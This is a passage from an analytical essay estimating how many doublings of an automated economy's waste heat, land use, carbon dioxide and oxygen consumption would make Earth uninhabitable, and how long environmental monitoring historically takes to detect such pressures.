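The estimate considers three amounts of warming. At about 6°C, ecological simulations suggest that biodiversity would collapse globally. Sherwood and Huber are the source for the second figure, 12°C, which would cause severe heat stress. At about 42°C, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse", in which so much water vapour rises high into the atmosphere that the oceans gradually escape into space. Solving the formula for Q gives 20, 42 and 172 watts per square metre, which are about nine, ten and twelve doublings from today's level. Setting the threshold for uninhabitability at 42°C rather than 12°C therefore adds only about two doublings.

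The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. For the 3.8 watts added by doubling carbon dioxide, the formula gives 1.2°C of warming, while climate scientists usually expect about 3°C. If waste heat caused as much warming per watt as carbon dioxide does, 15 watts would warm the Earth by 12°C, which would take just under nine doublings. Nobody knows how strong the feedbacks would be in such a hot climate, but nine to ten doublings is a fair range.

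Balbi and Lingam's main result is that energy growth of 1% a year would make the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from 1800, and energy use has grown 30-fold since then, so nearly five of the required doublings have already happened. They also calculate a ceiling of 0.85–0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their power use and puts level 1 at 10,000 terawatts. This seems to be a mistake, because by their own definition level 0.9 is 1,000 terawatts, or about 2 watts per square metre, which is less than the heating people already cause through greenhouse gases and other pollution. The 42°C threshold corresponds to level 1.09.

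Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use a similar heat balance but set the limit at a surface temperature of 100°C. They find that energy use growing at 15% a year, the recent rate for data centers, would heat the surface that much in 67 years. As the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, people would die long before then. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 12°C of warming would take about 47 years at the same growth rate. Both estimates assume that the whole world's energy use grows as fast as data centers' energy use, but data centers used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

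Blocking sunlight, for example with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or a sunshade in space, might offset the heat an automated economy produces. Offsetting 42 watts per square metre would mean blocking about 18% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would also reduce the light reaching crops.

### Solar power and dark panels

Nuclear and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A power station that turns a third of this energy into electricity releases three units of new heat for every unit of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. Solar panels capture sunlight, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) concludes that solar power is thermodynamically safe because it only redirects existing heat.

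Solar panels add some heat to the Earth because they are dark and absorb sunlight that paler ground would have reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat per unit of energy captured if they replaced a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight.

Real panels do worse because they are less efficient. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity, and the desert beneath it reflected 30%. The panel then absorbs an extra 20% of the light, so it adds one unit of heat per unit of electricity. That is a third as much as the power station adds, so a solar economy could double about one and a half more times before it produced the same heat. Over dark ground or open sea, panels would add very little heat. But if perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, they would warm it by about 27°C even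 without feedbacks.

### Land

A solar economy would probably run out of land first. Sunlight at the ground averages roughly 185 watts per square metre over day and night, so panels with 20% efficiency yield about 37 watts per square metre. Supplying today's 19 terawatts would take half a million square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain. After eight doublings, the panels would cover 131 million square kilometres, which is all the world's land except the roughly one-tenth used for crops. Solar farms usually leave gaps between rows, and if half the area were gaps, the economy would reach this limit after seven doublings.

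If all land reflected 30% of sunlight beforehand, covering it with these panels would add about 11 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet. With feedbacks, that would cause around 8°C of warming.

Land use is easier to change than heat, since builders can float panels on the sea or stack factories vertically. It also depends more on who owns the land. Industry could take the farmland first, because it is flat and near roads, and people would then starve after far fewer than seven doublings. Seven doublings is the point at which no arrangement could leave room for both industry and farming.

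### Carbon dioxide

Waste heat depends on how much energy the economy is using now. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so the danger depends on everything people have emitted. If emissions double every T years, the total emitted after n doublings is

current annual emissions × (T / ln 2) × (2^n − 1)

Forster and colleagues estimate that fossil and industrial emissions of carbon dioxide in 2025 were 38.9 billion tonnes. If each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3°C, 12°C of warming takes four doublings from the pre-industrial level, to about 4,400 parts per million. The air would have to gain about 31,000 billion tonnes of the gas. Plants and oceans now absorb roughly half of what people emit, but would have less time to do so in a fast-growing economy, so the emissions needed are between 31,000 and 62,000 billion tonnes. If emissions double every year, reaching that total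 takes nine to ten years. If they double every two years, it takes eight to nine doublings, or 16 to 18 years.

There may not be enough fossil fuel to make the Earth uninhabitable. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, use an estimate of 5,000 billion tonnes for all the fossil carbon that people could ever extract. Burning it would produce about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and, by the same arithmetic, warm the planet by roughly 8–10°C. The energy resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list contain about 16,000 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it in coal. Burning all of that would warm the planet by about 12°C, which Sherwood and Huber also considered possible from fossil fuels. Much of this coal may never be worth mining, especially if solar panels are cheap. An automated economy that ran on solar or nuclear power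 would emit far less carbon dioxide, though steelworks and cement kilns would also need new methods.

### Oxygen

In Critch's production web scenario, atmospheric oxygen is one of the resources that gradually run out. Burning fuel consumes oxygen, so the claim is easy to test.

Burning Keeling and colleagues' 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would use 1.6% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. That much carbon is 4.2 × 10^17 moles, and burning each mole in fossil fuel uses about 1.4 moles of oxygen, because the hydrogen in the fuel burns too. The total is 5.8 × 10^17 moles of oxygen, out of 3.7 × 10^19 in the atmosphere. Even burning Nachtrieb and Smith's larger resources would use only about 5%, which would leave the air at sea level with as much oxygen as people now breathe at an altitude of a little over 400 metres.

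Destroying nature would not suffocate people either, though it would starve them. Keeling and colleagues calculate that if photosynthesis stopped and all vegetation and soil decayed, oxygen would fall by only 1.2%.

Lowering the oxygen at sea level to the level at 4,000 metres, where many people live permanently, would mean removing 39% of it. This would require burning about 124,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 25 times Keeling and colleagues' estimate of what people could extract. Ancient rocks such as shale contain much more carbon, but most of it is too dilute to be worth extracting. If machines burned it anyway, the carbon dioxide would overheat the planet long before the loss of oxygen made it hard to breathe.

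*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* relies on a more alarming forecast, in which oxygen disappears completely within several thousand years. Keeling and colleagues object that this model extends a curve fitted to recent measurements without accounting for where the fuel would come from. Their own simulation, which includes fuel limits, closely matches the oxygen measurements from 1991 to 2018. Their objection is convincing, and stories about automated industry would be more plausible if they left out oxygen depletion.

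### Warming that arrives late

The planet warms slowly because about 90% of the excess heat goes into the ocean, which takes a lot of energy to warm. Forster and colleagues estimate that human influences now exert a total radiative forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre. Between 2013 and 2025, the Earth absorbed an average of 1.12 watts per square metre more than it radiated, a difference known as the energy imbalance. The 1.37°C of warming so far has therefore offset only about two of the three watts. If the forcing stayed constant, simple scaling suggests that warming would eventually reach about 2.1°C. The energy imbalance has more than doubled in a few decades, and Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* reports that temperatures could rise even faster as a result.

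In a fast-growing economy the lag would be much more serious. Winds and waves mix roughly the top 70 metres of the ocean. Warming that layer by 1°C takes about 6.5 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet, for a year. Meanwhile each degree of warming lets the Earth radiate about 1.3 watts more. If waste heat doubles every year, and so grows at a continuous rate of 0.69, the warming at the moment it reaches 15 watts is

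15 / (6.5 × 0.69 + 1.3) ≈ 2.6°C

Fifteen watts per square meter is enough to warm the planet by 12°C eventually. Thermometers would show about a fifth of that warming at first, and less if some of the heat had mixed into deeper water.

If people shut the machines down at that point, the waste heat would stop, the extra heat would begin to escape, and most of the 12°C of warming would never happen. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes would continue after the last furnace shut down, unless someone removed the gas. Ice sheets respond even more slowly and can keep melting for centuries after temperatures level off.

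### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much shorter estimate in their preprint *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They warn that heat accumulation will cause irreversible ecological collapse in less than 6.5 years, and that unrestrained AI could shorten this to four or five. They propose adding AI's waste heat as a tenth "planetary boundary" to the nine environmental limits that other scientists have suggested.

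The 6.5-year estimate is based on the planet being 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and each degree taking 4.76 × 10^23 joules, which leaves a margin of 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth is gaining heat at 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. Dividing the margin by the yearly gain gives 6.5 years.

Almost none of that heat comes from AI. The 1.36 watts is the whole planet's energy imbalance, which is mostly due to greenhouse gases. All human energy use releases 0.037 watts, less than 3% of it. Data centers use 1.5% of the world's electricity, so their heat is at most 0.0006 watts. Switching off every data center would lengthen the countdown by about a day, counting only their heat and not the carbon dioxide from their power stations. To shorten the countdown to four or five years, AI would have to release an average of 200–430 terawatts over that period, or 11 to 23 times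 as much power as humanity now uses for everything. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor", which is hard to reconcile with their paper's title.

The date itself is not absurd. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, published in Earth System Science Data (2026), projects that warming will pass 1.5°C even sooner, in about four years. Governments chose 1.5°C as a target in the Paris Agreement. Passing it will make heatwaves and floods worse and may destabilise some ice sheets, but it will not make the Earth uninhabitable.

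### Damage to civilisation comes first

A dangerous amount of warming is several doublings short of the end of the habitable world, but Zhu and Zhu treat them as the same in their countdown. Keeling and colleagues note that climate researchers already class 3°C of warming as catastrophic, and 5°C or more as "beyond catastrophic". At 3°C, harvests could fail in several regions at once and many people would have to leave their homes, but billions could still live outdoors. The table compares this with the danger level for each pressure.

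| Pressure | Today | Doublings to 3°C of warming | Doublings to the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat from nuclear or fossil energy | 0.037 watts per square metre | 6–7 | 9–10 |
| Carbon dioxide, with emissions doubling every year | 38.9 billion tonnes a year | 4–5 | 9–10, if there is enough coal |
| Land for solar panels | 0.5 million km² would supply all energy | does not apply | 7–8 |
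| Oxygen lost by burning fuel | about 0.003% a year | does not apply | out of reach with fossil fuels |

The figures for 3°C refer to eventual warming, so the lag applies to them too. Each figure also covers only one pressure, so an economy that burned coal while covering the land with solar panels would reach the danger level sooner.

In today's economy, damage to civilisation would probably slow the growth that caused it. Balbi and Lingam mention that a society that collapses uses less energy, which may save it from extinction. Factories without human workers, however, would not have to close because of a famine or a lethal heatwave, so an automated economy could keep growing through a catastrophe that had left governments unable to stop the growth.

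## How long Earth observation takes to notice something new

People have taken anything from a few hours to several decades to notice a new environmental harm and find its cause. The delay has depended more on how clearly the harm stood out and whether anyone was looking for it than on how dangerous it was.

### What sets the detection time

Temperatures, winds and forests vary naturally from year to year. The detection level of a pollutant, or of any other industrial pressure, is the smallest amount that monitoring can distinguish from this variation.

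In 1998 the atmospheric scientist Elizabeth Weatherhead and her colleagues published a formula for the number of years of monthly measurements that scientists need to detect a steady trend:

n = [3.3 × (σ/ω) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the typical scatter of the monthly readings around the trend, and ω is the trend per year. The number φ measures how closely one month's scatter resembles the next month's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The factor of 3.3 gives scientists a 90% chance of finding the trend with a standard statistical test.

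Suppose monthly global temperatures scatter by 0.1°C, the correlation between one month's deviation and the next (φ) is 0.8, and the world warms by 0.02°C a year. Scientists would need about 13 years of data to detect the warming. If the world warmed ten times as fast, they would need just under three.

The formula assumes that a steady instrument was already measuring the right quantity when the trend began. In practice, nobody may be measuring that quantity, instruments drift, and satellites fail. If a satellite fails before its successor reaches orbit, scientists may be unable to tell a real change from a difference between the two instruments. Coverage also matters, because a few remote stations can show that the whole atmosphere is changing without showing where the pollution comes from.

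### The ozone hole

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone above its Halley station in the 1950s. The ozone layer there was normally about 300 Dobson units thick in October, during the Antarctic spring. (A Dobson unit is a hundredth of a millimetre of pure ozone at ground-level pressure.) The October values began to fall in the late 1970s and were about 200 by 1984.

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin announced the ozone loss in May 1985. They had hesitated, partly because their instrument was old and partly because NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since 1978 and NASA had reported nothing unusual. They replaced the instrument and compared the readings with those from another British station before they published.

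Nimbus 7 had recorded the hole. NASA's software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as probable errors, because nobody had ever seen ozone that low, but it didn't discard them, as a popular version of the story claims. NASA scientists noticed the large number of flags in 1984, when they processed the data from the previous October. They checked against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which gave a normal reading of about 300, but that reading was wrong because the operators had been using the instrument incorrectly. By the time the NASA team had sorted this out, Farman's paper was in print. The satellite data then showed that the hole covered most of Antarctica.

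The delay was about six years from the first clear losses, even with a satellite overhead. Better sensors would hardly have shortened it, because scientists had set their error checks according to what they thought possible. This is a sensible way to catch faulty readings, but it makes new phenomena harder to find.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. But they expected a gradual loss high in the stratosphere, not a hole over Antarctica. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 established that CFCs had caused the hole.

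### The return of a banned gas

One of those gases, CFC-11, has provided two tests of the monitoring system. Industry began releasing it in the 1940s, and by 1974 emissions had reached about 350,000 tonnes a year, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. Nobody measured it in the air until James Lovelock did so in Ireland in the summers of 1970 and 1971, when emissions had been growing for almost thirty years.

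The second test came after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had ended all reported production of CFC-11 by 2010. Old insulating foam still leaked the gas, but the leak should have shrunk each year. Two networks monitored the gas, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other an international group of research stations called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE).

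*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The whole signal was a slowdown of about one molecule per trillion molecules of air per year, while the concentration was still falling.

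A slower decline did not prove that anyone was cheating. The winds might have changed, the upper atmosphere might have been destroying less of the gas, or the old foam might have been leaking faster. Montzka and colleagues worked through these possibilities:

- Other long-lived gases did not show the same slowdown, so a general change in the atmosphere was unlikely to be the whole explanation.
- The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north.
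- After 2012, autumn air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.
- To explain the emissions, old foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, which was improbable.

In the researchers' computer simulations, changing winds could account for at most half of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. They concluded that somebody was making the chemical again. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

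Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise in 2013. Montzka and his colleagues presented the odd readings at two conferences in 2016, but the title of their talks left open whether the weather was the cause. They submitted their paper in November 2017, and *Nature* published it in May 2018, five years after the rise began. In 2019 another study traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from downwind stations in South Korea and Japan.

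By then emissions were already falling. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these revised figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that excess CFC-11 emissions up to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast the old foam would have leaked anyway. They expect the excess to delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years. More emissions may follow, since manufacturers probably put much of the new CFC-11 into foam that will leak for decades.

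After the announcement in 2018, China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and NOAA (2021) presented the fall in emissions as a success for early warning. That is mostly fair, but Chipperfield and colleagues also found that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016. Some producers may therefore have cut back before the announcement.

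This was close to a best case for monitoring a slow change. CFC-11 has no natural sources, scientists had measured it continuously for four decades, and a treaty gave them a reason to look. Even so, they never found where the rest of the new emissions came from. Chipperfield and colleagues list 20 ground stations in the global networks, and none is in India or on the mainland of Africa or South America. If the new factories had been upwind of one of those regions, scientists would have detected the treaty violation without being able to tell who was responsible.

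### Carbon dioxide and the pandemic

Carbon dioxide is harder to monitor because plants and oceans exchange large amounts of it with the air. Emissions from fossil fuels and industry stayed flat from 2014 to 2016, yet the concentration rose by a record amount in both 2015 and 2016. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, caused this by making the land hotter and drier, so plants absorbed less.

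In 2017, Peters, Le Quéré and colleagues estimated in *Towards real-time verification of CO2 emissions* how long natural variation could hide a change in human emissions. They added up reported emissions, subtracted their models' estimate of what the land and oceans would absorb, and compared the result with the amount that stayed in the air. From year to year the two differed by about 3 billion tonnes.

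They then compared a world where emissions kept growing by 1% a year with one where emissions stopped growing. After ten years, emissions in the two worlds would differ by about 4 billion tonnes a year. Only then would the difference in the air exceed the 3 billion tonnes of noise, giving scientists a 68% chance of telling the worlds apart. They would need 20 years for 95% confidence, while governments review progress under the Paris Agreement every five years.

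The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test with a larger and more sudden change. In early April 2020, daily CO2 emissions were about 17% below the 2019 average, and over the whole year fossil emissions fell by about 5%, or 2 billion tonnes. This was probably the largest drop ever in tonnes, but it was smaller than the noise Peters and colleagues had found. The CO2 concentration at Mauna Loa rose about as fast as in previous years.

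Scientists did find traces of the drop by looking at regions instead of the whole planet. Using the Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 (OCO-2) satellite, Brad Weir and colleagues at NASA found 0.14 to 0.62 parts per million less carbon dioxide over many of the largest emitting regions than they would have expected without a pandemic. Penelope Pickers and colleagues measured carbon dioxide and oxygen at a single station on the English coast. Burning fossil fuel uses more oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide than plant decay does, so they could separate the two sources. They found that British fossil fuel emissions had fallen by roughly a quarter during the first lockdown.

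These methods cut the delay from years to months for a large regional change, but the delay for a global change of 1% a year is still ten years. Weir and Pickers also knew when the lockdowns had started and where to look, which observers would not know for a new and unexpected source. Longer records should help. *A Decade of Carbon Dioxide Data from Space Gets an Upgrade* (Stanley, 2026) describes an improved version of a ten-year satellite record.

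### The heat of 2023

In 2023, weather agencies knew within days of each month's end that global temperatures were breaking records, but the problem was finding the cause. September was about 0.5°C warmer than any previous September, and the year as a whole beat the previous record by around 0.15°C.

In March 2024 Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote that 2023 had been up to 0.2°C warmer than climate scientists could explain. El Niño had begun too late to account for the early records. Other possible causes were a 2020 rule that removed most of the sulphur from ship fuel, reducing pollution that had reflected some sunlight, and a volcanic eruption near Tonga that sent water vapour into the stratosphere. At the end of 2024 a German team showed that there were fewer low clouds and that the Earth was reflecting unusually little sunlight. This explained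 where the extra heat had come from, but not why low clouds had declined.

A year and a half or more is a short time by the standards of climate science. But temperature is measured all over the world, so a 0.2°C change is about as easy to see as a slow environmental change gets. A company accused of causing it could also have offered many other explanations.

### Events that stand out at once

Sudden events are much easier to detect. When North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, the explosion had the force of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. More than 20 seismic stations in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's network recorded the shock, and governments had a first estimate of its location within about two hours. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion had been nuclear.

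The network detects nuclear tests quickly because its designers knew what to look for. An explosion produces a sharp pulse, and its seismic waves differ from those of an earthquake. Governments had also already agreed that a test would matter, so analysts were watching for one.

Even when pollution is detected quickly, it can be difficult to establish who released it. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium within days. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

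An automated economy could cause sudden accidents of this kind, such as a chemical spill or a burst dam. Waste heat, carbon dioxide and land use would build up gradually, so the experience with CFC-11 and carbon dioxide is a better guide to them.

### Counting causes instead of effects

All the slow cases so far involved measuring what pollution did to the air or the climate. People can also measure what causes the pollution. During the pandemic, scientists used electricity use, road traffic and factory output to estimate within weeks how much emissions had fallen, while atmospheric measurements showed almost no change.

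Waste heat is far easier to detect by looking for the facilities that produce it than by measuring the warming it causes. If the world's energy use doubled, the extra waste heat would eventually warm the planet by only about 0.03°C. No thermometer network could detect that, but the power stations or solar farms that supplied the extra energy would be easy to see.

Suppose that people ignored all this and watched only the temperature while waste heat doubled every year. Because the ocean warms slowly, waste heat would have to reach about 1.2 watts per square metre before it had warmed the planet by 0.2°C, the size of the unexplained excess in 2023. That is five doublings from today. By then, energy use would be about 30 times what it is now, and climate scientists might still be debating whether clouds had caused the warming.

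New construction is also easy to find. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph nearly all the world's land every five days, in enough detail to show a single large building. Brazil's space agency has used satellite images since 2004 to send forest rangers frequent alerts about new clearings. Satellites can locate large methane leaks within days, though most alerts about these leaks go unanswered. Software, including AI, already does much of the analysis of these satellite images.

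Energy statistics are slower. The Energy Institute publishes each year's figures the following June, when the energy use they describe is on average about a year old. This delay hardly matters at today's rate of growth, but if energy use doubled every year, current use would be twice the published figure. Monthly electricity data would shorten the delay, at least in countries that collect them.

A small sector can also grow fast without noticeably changing national totals, as in the slower of Binder's two cases. Counting robot factories would reveal that growth well before GDP figures did.

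Counting causes can miss some of them. The official count of CFC-11 production after 2010 was close to zero, and only measurements of the air showed that it was wrong. The factories making it did not need to be large or look unusual from above. A count also helps only if people know what is dangerous. In the 1950s, chemical companies knew roughly how much CFC-11 they were selling but thought it was harmless. An automated economy would probably use materials that nobody makes today, and a satellite photograph of a new factory would not show whether its exhaust would damage the stratosphere.

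Known pressures are therefore easier to detect. Heat, carbon dioxide and land use can all be estimated from things people can count, so an industrial boom large enough to threaten habitability through them would be obvious long before the climate responded. People would have to detect an unfamiliar pollutant by its effects, as they did with CFCs.

### Signals that keep doubling

Fast growth makes its effects easier to detect. If the rate of carbon dioxide emissions began to double every year from the 41.5 billion tonnes a year that Peters and colleagues estimated for 2017, the first year's total would be about 60 billion tonnes. Even if plants and oceans absorbed half of the extra 18 billion tonnes, the remaining 9 billion would be three times the noise. Scientists would need about one year to confirm this change, compared with ten years for a change of 1% a year.

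The calculation is less reassuring for a source that starts small. The same logarithm gives the number of doublings before detection if the detection level replaces the danger level.

Suppose a new industry emits about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.1% of current world emissions. To stand out clearly in the global record, it would have to add about 6 billion tonnes a year to the air, twice the noise in the record, which means emitting about 12 billion. That would take a little over eight doublings. Scientists looking only at the global concentration would find the industry in about eight years if it doubled every year, and in about 190 years if it grew by 3% a year.

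An industry that doubles every year would still be at half the detection level one year before it is detected. An instrument twice as sensitive would detect an industry one doubling time earlier, which is only one year in this case but more than 20 years for an industry growing at 3% a year.

Some delays do not shrink when the signal grows faster. Montzka and colleagues' paper took six months from submission to publication. A new satellite usually takes several years to design, build and launch, and an industry that doubles annually could grow 30-fold in that time. Scientists can work faster, as they did in 2020, but only if they believe there is an emergency.

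### The instruments in late 2026

Montzka works at NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which also runs the long-term carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa and the South Pole. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have closed the lab and all of NOAA's other research laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell (2025). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Congress instead kept NOAA's funding essentially level in the final bill.

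The White House budget office then held back $4.28 million that Congress had approved for the laboratory. The money funded University of Colorado scientists who work there, and on 1 April 2026 the university warned that it would have to furlough them after mid-May. The budget office released the funds on 16 April, and the university withdrew the furlough notices (CU Boulder, *University statement on NOAA GML funding*, 2026).

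The administration's 2027 proposal would again end funding for the monitoring network, including Mauna Loa, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The House committee's bill would cut NOAA's total funding by only about 1% from its 2026 level (Congressional Research Service, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*). In August 2026 the government also ended its support for the Arctic Report Card, NOAA's 20-year-old survey of the region (ABC News, *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report*, 2026).

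NASA's two carbon satellite missions came closer to ending in the summer of 2025, when the agency's leaders told staff to plan the shutdown of OCO-2 and of OCO-3, a similar instrument on the International Space Station. In the dispute that followed, a Senate committee rejected the proposed terminations (Eos, *Carbon (Ac)Counting*). On 14 August 2026, NASA signed agreements that hand the operation of both missions to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for up to five years (NASA, 2026). NASA still owns the instruments, and each side pays its own costs. Caltech has promised to keep the data public, and on 1 December it announced a centre to turn them into products for scientists, farmers and forest managers (Caltech, 2026).

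NASA's Terra satellite stopped collecting scientific data on December 1, 2026, after 27 years (NASA, *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026*). One of its instruments, CERES, measured the sunlight Earth reflects and the heat it radiates, which scientists use to track the planet's energy imbalance. Newer satellites carry the same type of instrument, so the record continues.

Most of the system has survived, but it depends heavily on the US government. NOAA runs one of the two networks that detected the CFC-11 emissions, and NASA helps pay for the other. Even a short interruption would leave a permanent gap in the record, because nobody can collect the missing air samples later.

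## Counting the doublings left after detection, and why people misjudge them

The time between the first possible detection of a growing pressure and disaster depends on how many doublings separate the two. If monitoring can first detect the pressure at an amount d and the danger level is D, it has to double log₂(D/d) times. Each doubling takes T years, so

lead time = T × log₂(D/d)

If the danger level is 32 times the detection level, the pressure has to double five times, because 2^5 = 32. The lead time is then 125 years if the pressure doubles every 25 years, five years if it doubles every year, and five months if it doubles every month.

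| Share of danger level reached | Time left, doubling every 25 years | Time left, doubling every year | Time left, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 125 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| 6% | 100 years | 4 years | 4 months |
| 12.5% | 75 years | 3 years | 3 months |
| 18% | 62.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 months |
| 25% | 50 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| 50% | 25 years | 1 year | 1 month |

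If the danger level is 32 times the detection level, the pressure has grown by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, halfway through the lead time, so it is at only 18% of the danger level. Earlier detection makes the halfway point look even more harmless. If the danger level is 1,000 times the detection level, the pressure is at about 3% of the danger level halfway through.

Raising the danger level adds less time than one might expect. NSTA's *Exponential growth and doubling time*, a lesson for science teachers, gives the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. If they spread into three more bottles, they have four times the space but fill it by 12:02.

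The formula applies only if the growth rate stays constant. If cheaper machines doubled the growth rate after the first three doublings, the last two would take six months each, and the lead time would shrink from five years to four.

Fast growth can also reduce the number of doublings left, because some signals lag behind their causes. The ocean delays warming, so if waste heat doubled every year, people who watched only thermometers would not notice it until it reached about 1.2 watts per square metre. It would then take about five doublings to reach 42 watts, the danger level without climate feedbacks, or between three and four to reach 15 watts, the danger level with feedbacks. If waste heat doubled every month, the ocean would have even less time to warm, and the heat would reach 11 watts before the planet had warmed by a noticeable 0.2°C. It would pass 15 watts about two weeks later.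 People who counted power stations would have much more warning.

### When harm depends on the total

The harm from carbon dioxide, unlike waste heat, depends on the total released so far. When emissions have doubled steadily for a long time, that total equals the current yearly flow multiplied by T/ln 2, or about 1.44 × T. The total therefore doubles as often as the flow, and the lead time formula works for both.

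Stopping the growth of a pressure helps more when the harm depends on the yearly flow than when it depends on the accumulated total. Suppose people hold the flow constant once the pressure reaches half its danger level. If the harm depends on the flow, the pressure stays at half the danger level. If it depends on the total, emissions over the next 1.44 doubling times equal all earlier emissions combined, and the total reaches the danger level. With annual doubling, the freeze extends the time left only from 12 months to about 17. Freezing the flow when the total is at 1/32 of the danger level would extend it from five years to about 45.

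Each year of delay in responding also adds proportionally more to total emissions when an industry grows fast. An industry that doubles every 25 years has already released the equivalent of about 36 years of emissions at its current level, so one more year at that level adds about 3% to the total. For an industry that doubles every year, one more year at its current level adds 69%.

### The lily pond

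The environmental scientist Donella Meadows illustrated the problem with what she called "an old French riddle". A water lily doubles in size each day and will cover your pond in 30 days, choking everything else that lives there. The plant looks small for a long time, so you decide to leave it alone until it covers half the pond. On what day will that be? The answer is day 29, which leaves one day to cut it back. Someone who notices the lily on day 25, when it covers about 3% of the pond, has five days.

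Meadows and her co-authors had already printed the lily riddle, which shows how late the growth becomes obvious, in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). They called it a French riddle for children and thanked the mathematician Robert Lattès for telling it to them. It is unclear how old the riddle was by then, but the chessboard legend, which shows how large the final number becomes, is certainly much older. In the legend, a ruler promises the inventor of chess one grain of wheat for the first square, doubling the number for each square after that. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, cite a version by the medieval biographer Ibn Khallikan and put the total at about 18 billion billion grains.

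Psychologists now use the lily as a test question. In their version, the plants take 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long they take to cover half of it. The correct answer is 47 days, though 24 is tempting.

### Early experiments

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a steadily doubling quantity grows. In the best-known early study of it, published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to guess intuitively its value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir report that in some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Showing participants the numbers as a curve did not improve their guesses.

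Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted the guesses with a formula in which people take account of only part of the exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the typical fraction as 0.20 for people who saw numbers and 0.04 for people who saw graphs. The pollution index really multiplied by 2.72 each year. Someone who takes in a fifth of the exponent continues the series as if it multiplied by 1.22, and so predicts about 400. Someone who takes in 0.04 of it predicts about 180. (The formula has a second number, which scales the guesses up or down and which this example leaves out.)

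A person who perceives only a fifth of the exponent would estimate the lead time as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is. They would expect a five-year lead time to last 25 years.

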